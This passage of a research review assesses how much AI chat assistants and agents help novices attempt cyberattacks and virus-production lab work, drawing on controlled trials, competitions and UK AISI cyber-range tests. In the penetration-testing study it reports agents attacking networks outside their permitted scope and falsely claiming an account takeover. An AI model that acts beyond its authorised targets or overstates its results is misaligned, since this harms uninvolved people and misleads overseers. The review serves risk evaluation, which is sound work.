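A larger trial would not have helped much with the harder chains. When almost everybody in both groups fails, the results can't show whether the AI got people nearly to the end or didn't help at all.

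Although the RAND trial is only weak evidence that chat assistants gave no uplift, it is good evidence that 2025 chat assistants seldom got a beginner through a hard attack chain in eight hours. If none of 78 people with AI completes a chain, the true success rate for similar people under the same conditions is probably below 4%. A few people in the trial may have succeeded, which would raise this limit somewhat.

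### Getting one step further

Counting the steps people complete gives more information from a small trial than recording only whether they finish. Che, Poveda and colleagues did this in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, using eight tasks that an unskilled attacker might realistically attempt. The tasks covered five kinds of activity in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' behaviour, and experts checked that each step was feasible. Thirty-eight novices made 101 attempts, some with code written by AI models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet.

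Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.16 to 1.71 steps. This suggests some benefit, but it could be close to zero or close to two steps.

The group with AI code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were an independent coin toss, that group would lead in at least seven tasks about 3.5% of the time. The tasks were not quite independent, because some people attempted several.

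A separate analysis by task estimated a 0.59 probability that a randomly chosen participant with AI code would do better than one without it. The result was inconclusive because the interval, from 0.46 to 0.72, included 0.5, which would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute this to limited statistical power, since the analysis had only eight tasks. The first result is still fairly good evidence that the code helped with these attempts, but it remains uncertain how consistently the code would help from one task to another.

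Che and colleagues also found larger gains among weaker performers. Among people who had worked both with and without AI code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of this could be luck, since people who ranked low because they got an unsuitable task would tend to do better on the next one even without AI. But the finding is consistent with the larger gain for novices in the RAND trial.

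An extra step is much less useful to an attacker than a completed attack. Che and colleagues judged that most of the ten models they tested wrote functionally complete code. If the novices had code of similar quality, missing code cannot be the main reason they didn't get further. They may have struggled to run it, adapt it or work out why it had failed, which are tasks an assistant leaves to the person.

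### A laboratory comparison

Biology researchers have also tested whether a chat assistant enables beginners to do long, skilled work, and they recorded more about what went wrong. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks modelling the work of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

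Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had designed the trial assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and 19% without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had much less statistical power than planned. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

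The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

As in the security studies, AI appeared to help people get further without helping them finish. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of people succeeded with AI than without. Someone who fails an early step usually misses the later ones too, so the 22 results are not independent. The clearest benefit was in keeping cells alive and growing, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Using a statistical model that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible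 range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

AI made no visible difference to how many people dropped out. Of the 25 who left early or missed too many sessions, 13 had AI and 12 did not. But participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, which gave them a reason to keep coming even when they were making no progress. An unpaid attacker might quit sooner, or might persist longer if they expected a large payoff.

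Some of the obstacles were specific to laboratories. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle equipment or recognise healthy cells from a video. A computer attack consists mostly of text and code, which a chat assistant can read and write. The laboratory result may therefore understate how much the same models could help an unskilled attacker.

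### When the AI does better alone

AI helped beginners far more in a study with no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave participants difficult biology questions and programming tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each.

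AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an increase of about 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues report a 4.16-fold improvement, which is the increase in the odds of a correct answer. Beginners with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert results, although the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question.

The results probably differ from those of the laboratory trial largely because success was defined differently. Most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues required only a correct answer, while beginners in the laboratory and security trials also had to act on the answer and deal with the result. The one test on which AI made no clear difference was a virus design task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so people without AI already had much of the help they needed.

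Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions to the AI models without a person involved. The models often did better alone.

| Test | Beginners with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert-level questions | 28% | 21% (best model) |

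On the first two tests, the AI's answers got worse after passing through a beginner. Part of the reason may be that beginners trusted the AI too little. About 83% tried to verify its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred to the AI more tended to score higher. The usual advice to check an AI's work may not help someone who knows too little to check it well.

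Beginners also trusted wrong answers. When those with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. People without AI were even more overconfident, and were right about 35% of the time when they said the same. Beginners could therefore reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, so telling them either to trust the AI more or to trust it less would fix only one of these problems.

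However, the comparison exaggerates how much the beginners contributed to the failures. The table mostly shows results for the best model, which researchers can identify after marking the answers but a beginner has to guess in advance. Even the best model got half the molecular biology questions wrong, so it would still have made many errors without a beginner involved. In the last row, where beginners did better than the AI, some had found the questions posted in full online, which led Zhang and colleagues to stop collecting data for that test early.

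A more general problem with applying such results to attacks is that an expert wrote each test question and included the information needed to answer it. Even an AI that answers alone is relying on that expert. An unskilled attacker facing an unfamiliar system has to decide what to ask and which details to include, as the students on Replit did when they reported that something still wasn't working. A model's score on prepared questions doesn't measure how well it would answer the attacker's questions.

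### What held the beginners back

Refusals are another possible explanation for the small gains in the RAND trial. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a query, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient.

Developers intend refusals, so refusals are not a form of unreliability. The distinction matters for predictions because making a model more reliable would not stop it from refusing, while switching to an equally capable model without safeguards would avoid the refusals. If refusals caused most of the failures, the trial provides little evidence about how much unreliability protects people.

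The trial's design can't show how many failures the refusals caused. Comparing participants who were refused with those who weren't would be misleading, because people who get further into an attack probably ask more questions that a model refuses. A better test would randomly assign participants to a model with safeguards or the same model without them.

The biology studies provide indirect evidence that refusals are not the whole explanation. Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests, turned off. Beginners still had little success, though the models themselves might have refused some questions. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards. Developers may restrict biology and hacking differently, so neither result shows how much refusals mattered in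 the RAND trial.

Many of the failures could also have been due to lack of time. Eight hours is short for someone learning a new subject, and a real attacker could continue the next day. But if people had only been too slow, an AI that doubled their speed should have let many more of them finish. Almost everyone failed the harder chains even with AI, which suggests that most people were either stuck or far from the end. Finishing times can help distinguish these cases. If people are still finishing at a steady rate when the trial ends, more time would probably produce more successes, but if the last success came hours earlier, the remaining participants are more likely to be stuck.

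Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, but few of them finished. Hong and colleagues found that people who used the AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that AI use made no difference, because the range of uncertainty was wide and people who are struggling may ask for more help.

Separating model error from user error requires reading the conversations. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues examined transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial. They focused on a task in which people first had to choose the right materials from a list, a purely mental step, and then do the laboratory work.

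The notebooks showed that 31 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong materials or the wrong method in their last attempt, so they could not have succeeded regardless of manual skill. Of the 29 who chose correctly, 12 completed the task, a success rate of 41% for the manual work. The original records had implied a rate of only 21%, which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. They showed that 56 people had requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones.

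In the transcripts, the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that these mistakes may partly explain the low uplift. The failures also depended on the user, because an expert might have rejected the same advice. In the recovery formula, the models' errors lowered p, and the beginners' inability to notice them kept r low.

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the important mistakes and handled poorly written prompts much better. The second finding makes it harder to separate model error from user error. When a beginner leaves out an important detail and the model guesses wrongly, the failure looks like the user's fault, but the model's weakness was part of the cause if a newer model answers the same prompt correctly. Some of the mistakes beginners made in 2025 may therefore stop mattering even if beginners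 learn nothing.

It remains unclear how much a person's involvement reduces performance when the model and task stay the same. A trial of security tasks could measure this by also testing the AI alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, but the RAND trial compared only people with and without AI. RAND's later retest, in which agents solved the same challenges, used newer models and also removed most of the person's work, so we can't tell which change made the difference.

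## Studies of people directing AI agents in security tests

Participants in the trials of chat assistants had to run code and interpret the results themselves. An agent does both for a beginner, but skill still matters if agents often get stuck and only someone with technical knowledge can help them.

### Forty testers, half of them with an agent

Penetration testers attack computer systems with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with penetration testing experience and matched them into 20 pairs by background. In each pair, one member, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, while the other had to work without AI.

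Each tester had eight hours to attack their own copy of a simulated company network. They knew only the address of its entry point and which parts they had permission to test. Some machines were accessible from outside, and the rest were on internal networks that testers could reach only by first breaking into one of those machines. Experts scored each proven weakness from 1 point, for information with no demonstrated harm, to 8 points, for complete control of a machine. The researchers also had the agent attack the network once on its own.

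| | People with the agent | People without AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Mean number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 65% | 15% | No |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen people with the agent reached the internal network, compared with three without it. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about three experiments in a thousand.

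Skill still mattered. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, while the best score with the agent was 135. Twelve of the 13 people who got inside with the agent used the same way in. Two of the three who got inside without AI used a different one, which nobody with the agent managed to exploit.

The agent alone outscored the average person who had its help, so it could have been responsible for most of the gain in score. The people seem to have helped the agent reach the internal network, but the evidence for that is weak because it comes from a single run in which the agent failed to get in alone. Even if the agent alone had the same 65% chance of getting in as the people using it, it would fail in 35% of runs. A stronger model might also have got in without help.

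None of the participants was a beginner. In each group, one person had practical experience of testing projects, six had established hands-on experience, ten had done sustained independent work and three had extensive experience of real attacks for clients. Yu and colleagues do not break the results down by experience, so the experiment shows that an agent helps trained people but not whether it helps the less trained more. Seven of the 20 people with the agent never got past the outer machines, despite their training.

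### What the testers told the agent

All 20 people with the agent began by handing it the whole task, but they kept intervening. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, with a median of 44 per person. People told the agent what to do next in 48% of the interventions, restricted or stopped it in 21%, gave it information in 17%, and approved something it had proposed in 17%. They pointed out a mistake in only 40, less than 4%. About two thirds of the interventions left the agent on the path it was already following, and most of the others moved it to a different one.

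Some of the most useful interventions took little technical knowledge. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester told it to search more widely, and it then found a way in. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. A beginner could have given the first tester's instruction, and a strongly motivated attacker probably would have.

Other interventions depended on judgement. One tester saw that the agent had stalled on one application and redirected it to another, which led into the internal network. When the agent worked alone, it kept attacking the first application and never reached that network. Another tester knew from experience that an attempt was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate. The agent found the fault and then took full control of an internal machine. Yu and colleagues did not classify interventions by how much knowledge they required,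 so it is unclear how many of the 1,131 interventions a beginner could have made.

People who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70. Of two testers whose agents processed about the same amount of text, one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Some of this correlation probably arises because an attack that is going well gives a person more decisions to make.

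The testers also let many false claims through. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses reported by people using the agent, compared with about 19% of those reported by people without AI. In one report, the agent described taking over an account when it had only found a suspected way to do so. A beginner would be even less likely than these trained testers to notice that such a claim was false.

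### Actions outside the permitted targets

Of the 20 people with the agent, 15 attacked or scanned something they had no permission to test, compared with two of the 20 without AI. The agent group made 505 such attempts, and the group without AI made eight. Four people made 87% of the 505, but the difference in how many people made unauthorized attempts remains when Yu and colleagues exclude those four and their partners. The agent alone made 73 attempts.

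Some of the agent's behaviour resembles goal drift. In one run, the agent discovered a network it was not permitted to test and started testing it without being asked. In another, it proposed a forbidden network as one of several options, and the tester picked it. The agent treated that choice as permission and continued even after recognising that the original instructions excluded the network.

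A criminal has no permitted targets, so these actions would not count as failures in the same way. But they show that a person can lose track of what an agent is attacking. An agent that strays from its target wastes the attacker's time and gives defenders more activity to notice. It could also harm people the attacker never meant to attack.

### Problems testers report

Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, nearly all of them in mainland China. Their median experience was three years. Of the 159 who had used AI for testing in the previous year, only 9% relied mainly on a chat assistant. Most (87%) said the AI still needed some human intervention.

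These users could each name up to two common problems. The most frequent, at 40%, was trouble with complicated environments, such as keeping track of logins and connections across several machines. Misunderstanding the target or choosing the wrong direction was second (37%), followed by attack code that did not work (31%). The answers varied with how much of the work people handed over.

| Problem | AI helps with small parts | AI does assigned subtasks | Person and AI decide together | AI pursues the whole goal |
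|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated environments | 39% | 59% | 46% | 25% |
| Misunderstood target or direction | 56% | 33% | 43% | 28% |
| Attack code that fails | 39% | 37% | 39% | 18% |
| Wrong technical judgements | 17% | 19% | 28% | 33% |
| Straying beyond scope or safety limits | 6% | 26% | 17% | 43% |

People who gave the AI a whole goal complained half as often about code that failed, perhaps because an agent can run its code and fix errors before anyone sees them. They complained more often about wrong technical judgements and about the AI straying from the task. Wrong judgements often produce no visible error, so the remaining problems are harder for beginners to catch.

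The columns describe different people, though, and the first includes only 18. People who delegate everything may have better agents or easier targets. Because each person could name only two problems, the other complaints tend to fall when one rises.

### Less experienced people with AI

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows one student at the University of Klagenfurt in Austria who was learning to solve capture-the-flag challenges with an agent. The student, one of the paper's two authors, had taken only one university course in security but had about six years of work experience running computer systems. The agent mostly used Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old models.

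The student attempted five challenges from a national competition and solved four. For comparison, Schachner and Wachter surveyed 29 people who had tried the same challenges, though only four to 18 of them answered questions about each one. On a challenge labelled hard, the student took four hours, while respondents averaged nearly eight. But the student usually needed more attempts than most respondents, and had not solved the fifth challenge, in cryptography, after 20 attempts and ten hours. Only one of the four respondents who reported on that challenge had solved it, so it was hard for people with experience too.

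The agent failed to operate a debugging program on another challenge, and the student had to do part of the work by hand. That solution took seven hours, compared with an average of less than two for the others. Someone without a technical background might not have finished. The student also had early access and support from the agent's makers. The case shows that an agent can help a technically capable newcomer find a starting point, which the student described as the main obstacle, but it provides little evidence about people who have never worked with computers.

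*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. The participants had a chat assistant and generally ran its suggestions themselves, typically sending back the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands and programs it suggested.

Of the participants with little expertise in either security or AI, 85% solved at most one challenge. Some kept resubmitting the whole challenge to the assistant, hoping for a better answer, much like the vibe coders who repeated their prompts. This worked 13% of the time, about half the usual success rate for novices. By contrast, 64% of people with little security knowledge but high AI expertise reached middling or high scores. Tang and colleagues suggest that skill with AI partly made up for missing security knowledge.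 However, they measured AI expertise by how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so these participants were not new to such challenges.

Agents using the same models did better without the students. The best scored 4,900 points, enough for second place in the contest, and Claude Code scored 4,600. Tang and colleagues then asked the developers of the best agent to help it with the five challenges it had failed. They solved two more, which raised the total to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

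One of those two challenges involved a program that needed a graphical display, which the agent's computer did not have, and the agent used up its budget trying to run it. A person with experience of similar programs then told it to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. This help took little effort but a good deal of knowledge, so an agent can do most of the work and still need an expert for a few minutes.

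### A competition with 1,078 teams

Hack The Box, a company that runs security competitions and sells training, published the largest comparison of teams with and without agents. Over three days in November 2025, 1,078 teams attempted at least one of 36 challenges. 120 teams used agents, often with people supervising them, and the other 958 worked without AI. According to Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, 73% of the teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others.

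Hack The Box announced in a press release that AI had raised output 4.1-fold for elite teams and 1.4-fold across all teams. Those figures measure speed, because they come from the median time successful teams took to solve each challenge. The share of challenges solved shows the opposite pattern.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with agents, relative to teams without | Speed with agents, relative to teams without |
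|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Strong teams thus gained more speed, while the advantage in solving challenges was largest when the comparison included weaker teams. This difference is partly unavoidable, because a team that can already solve most of the challenges has little room to solve more but can still work faster. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with an agent solved 32.

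AI agents may even have slowed weaker teams down. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without AI. Hack The Box blames unproductive loops that the teams failed to stop. Another possibility, as in the RAND trial, is that AI let weak participants slowly finish challenges they would otherwise have abandoned.

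Teams chose whether to compete with AI, so the comparison does not isolate its effect. A team that had prepared an agent for the event may have been more committed than one that tried a single challenge and left. More than half of the teams without AI solved nothing, which greatly increases the apparent advantage of agents. Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies should train their staff to direct AI. This is a reason to judge that advice separately from the measurements, though not to reject the data.

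A later brief, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at the company's main 2026 competition for businesses had registered agents, although only 54 teams in the whole event had. The company acknowledges that this does not prove the agents caused the better results. Strong teams may adopt new technology sooner.

### Does AI narrow or widen the skill gap?

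In the trials of chat assistants, beginners seem to gain most. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Each of the 24 novices and 24 experts examined two programs and had an AI assistant for one of them, chosen at random. The assistant could explain and label code, but the person had to conduct the investigation.

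The assistant raised novices' understanding per unit of time by about 98%, bringing them level with the experts. The experts gained almost nothing, and false claims about security weaknesses misled some of them. The novices were not complete beginners, since Basque and colleagues mainly recruited people who had already used AI for this work. But random assignment makes this much better evidence about skill than the competition.

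The Hack The Box figures on challenges solved fit this finding, because the advantage shrinks among stronger teams. But the two studies conflict on speed. Novices appeared to gain more speed than technical participants in the RAND trial, while elite teams gained by far the most in the Hack The Box competition.

How much a user's skill matters depends partly on the difficulty of the task, and it hardly matters when an agent can do the whole task. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, describe an agent that solved 20 challenges from a beginners' contest in less than ten minutes. Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Machines*, gave agents the two programs from the study by Basque and colleagues. Three of the nine models, working alone, performed about as well as the ten best human participants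 at understanding the programs. They took about 11 minutes, while the people took between 47 and 75 minutes on average. On tasks of this size, a beginner with a good agent can match an expert without understanding the program.

The developers' hints in the contest show that harder tasks leave more room for expertise. In the competition data, the agents' advantage in solve rate rose from 2.4 times on very easy challenges to 3.9 times on medium ones, then fell to 3.0 times on hard ones, which also suggests a limit. However, ratios can mislead when few teams succeed. Agents raised the solve rate from 19% to 43% on very easy challenges, a gain of 24 percentage points, and from 6% to 20% on easy ones, a larger ratio but a gain of only 14 points.

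Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the speed result, because Hack The Box compared the times of teams that had solved the same challenge. The type of AI system may matter more here. A chat assistant's explanations help most when users don't already know the material, whereas an agent's speed helps users who can keep it from wasting time. *AI In Cybersecurity Education (2026)* reports that teams giving AI more autonomy completed more challenges, especially where fast repeated attempts were important. But weak users got stuck using either type of system, and none of these researchers tested the same beginners and experts with both.

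Agents also differ greatly in ability. With the same Claude model, Claude Code solved 11 of the 17 challenges set by Tang and colleagues, while an older research agent solved three. In the Hack The Box competition, a team with a good agent would probably have been faster and ranked higher than an equally skilled team with a poor one.

Self-selection is the most serious problem with the claim that experts gain most. Hack The Box sorted teams by their competition results, which AI had already affected, so beginners with an excellent agent could count as elite. Some of the top teams may also have been specialists in building agents. The best agent in the study by Tang and colleagues was a commercial product that had ranked among the leaders in the Hack The Box event. If the company ranked teams with agents separately, the top 5% of them consisted of just six teams.

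The evidence that AI narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers on short, well-defined tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it widens the gap overall. On longer attacks, expertise probably still helps when an agent stalls or falsely reports success. An unskilled attacker can tell the agent to keep trying or buy a better one, but choosing a more promising route still takes knowledge unless the agent can make that choice itself.

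## What AI agents achieve with little human help

The penetration testers studied by Yu and colleagues each intervened dozens of times, sometimes using judgement that a beginner lacks. If an agent can finish an attack without such help, the user's lack of skill no longer protects the victim. Tests since early 2026 indicate that agents can do this, at least against targets that nobody is actively defending. Before those tests, it still seemed some way off, and TechInformed reported that the International AI Safety Report, a review by experts from many countries, focused on AI's lack of reliability over long tasks.

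### RAND's retest

RAND's retest, published in June 2026, is a rare comparison of two generations of AI on the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues used Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, including the harder ones that nearly everyone had failed in 2025, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions and did little else except work around processes that had hung.

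The agent did the work that participants in 2025 had to do themselves. The repair rate r in the recovery formula therefore depended almost entirely on the agent, and the person's own ability to make repairs mattered only when a process hung.

However, the people running these agents were researchers, not beginners. A hung process may show no error message, and many of the people Shome and colleagues watched did not realise that a frozen agent had failed. A beginner might wait hours before restarting it. Some beginners would also find installing Claude Code daunting, although Sperisen and colleagues say this barrier is falling quickly, partly because a chatbot can help with it.

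The retest also had no control group and didn't compare beginners with experts using the same agent. It shows that these challenges now take little skill, but not whether more skill would still help. Since hardly anyone without AI completed the harder challenges in the 2025 trial, the agent probably gives a large uplift to anyone who can operate it as the researchers did.

The times and costs are slightly less certain because Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the same target. The same thing could happen outside a test if the owner of a system has only partly repaired it after an earlier break-in.

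### Measuring the length of task an agent can finish

The retest covered only three attack chains. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a broader measure, which uses self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness. AISI rates each task by how long a security expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimates each model's 80% horizon from its success rates on the tasks. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

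AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Leaving out any single model moved the February estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software engineering tests. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted.

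AISI put the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or about 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, reaching an eight-hour horizon would take about 23 months.

| Doubling time | Time from 16 minutes to eight hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 39 months | December 2028 |
| 4.7 months | 23 months | August 2027 |
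| What happened | 7 months | April 2026 |

Six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit.

The comparison exaggerates the speed-up somewhat. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model for security work when it came out, so the best model's time horizon was already longer than 16 minutes. But even if it was twice as long, reaching eight hours would have taken 18 months at one doubling every 4.7 months. Doublings may also differ in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's tasks.

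Six tasks are also too few to establish an 80% horizon of eight hours. A model that could solve only 80% of all tasks of that length would still have a 26% chance of being able to solve all six tasks in a random sample. AISI says that its tasks are too short to show where the newest models' reliability begins to fall, and that it is unclear whether the two models represent a new trend or a single jump.

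Other tests make it unlikely that the jump is a quirk of AISI's tasks. Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that leading models can now solve some challenges that were once unsolvable under its test conditions. Irregular kept these challenges private, so the models are less likely to have learned the solutions in training.

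### METR's estimates for software tasks

METR's measurements of ordinary software work show a similar acceleration, though the estimate for each model is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast from that January that the best model would have a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the forecast already looked much too conservative to Cotra, who had since joined METR. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could solve most of METR's tasks.

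Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time, was only about an hour, roughly a twelfth of its 50% horizon. If its failure rate had been constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would have been about a third of the 50% horizon.

The longest tasks are the hardest to measure. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more when it enlarged its set of tasks in January, and had estimated the other times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used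 more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could change even the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

By November 2026, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. For judging what attackers can do, the trend in time horizons is more informative than any single model's horizon, because an error of a factor of two in a horizon amounts to one doubling, or a few months of progress.

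### Attacking a whole network

Time horizons are measured on separate tasks, but an attacker has to connect many steps. AISI tests this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On one undefended range, The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. The range represents a company with about 20 computers, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack.

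GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, including an earlier version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, so abilities can improve noticeably between versions of the same model.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of reliability. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and three successes with a rate from 7% to 65%. It is therefore uncertain how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, though both could finish it.

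Retrying often achieved little in METR's tests, but outcomes on this range varied from run to run, so an attacker could benefit from starting again. If each new run by GPT-5.5 had a 30% chance of success, four runs would give a 76% chance of at least one success. A beginner can restart an agent without understanding why it failed, as long as the failed attempt has not alerted anyone or damaged the target.

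Beginners can also get better results by spending more on tokens. AISI limits its short tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. On the ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit more from larger budgets than older ones did. An agent can use the extra tokens to try other approaches and fix its mistakes, so money can partly make up for a user's lack of skill. At the advertised price, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which is little by the standards of most crimes.

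### A harder range with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones planted weaknesses for a model to find. AISI built its next range, Zero Energy, as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The network followed many standard defensive practices and had no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help.

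| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs make it likely that the true success rate under the same conditions is at least 78%. This is much stronger evidence of reliability than six successes in ten runs on The Last Ones, and the network was harder.

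Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the agents received only an objective. They formed theories about how the systems worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Beginners debugging programs are especially bad at forming and testing theories, so these agents did the part of recovering from errors that an unskilled user can't. They also worked this way for many hours, whereas a chat assistant would have needed a person to carry out each step.

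GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra had complete success. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. The failure was hard to predict from its scores on shorter tests. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it scored 94% on individual challenges that simulated network attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. AISI's results don't show whether small differences added up over the long chain of steps or the older model got stuck on one step that it could never do.

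The test was easier than its designers intended. A network configuration mistake gave the models access to internal systems from the start, as if they had already gained a foothold, although they had no login details. One set of Windows security features was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks. Thesis9 points out that a smaller network offers fewer ways in but is also less confusing.

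These flaws may explain an apparent conflict with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. A network can follow many good practices and still lack some of the protections of a fully hardened system. AISI plans to test two separate starting points in the next version of Zero Energy, one outside the network and one inside it. This should show whether the models are as good at breaking into the network as they are at moving around once inside.

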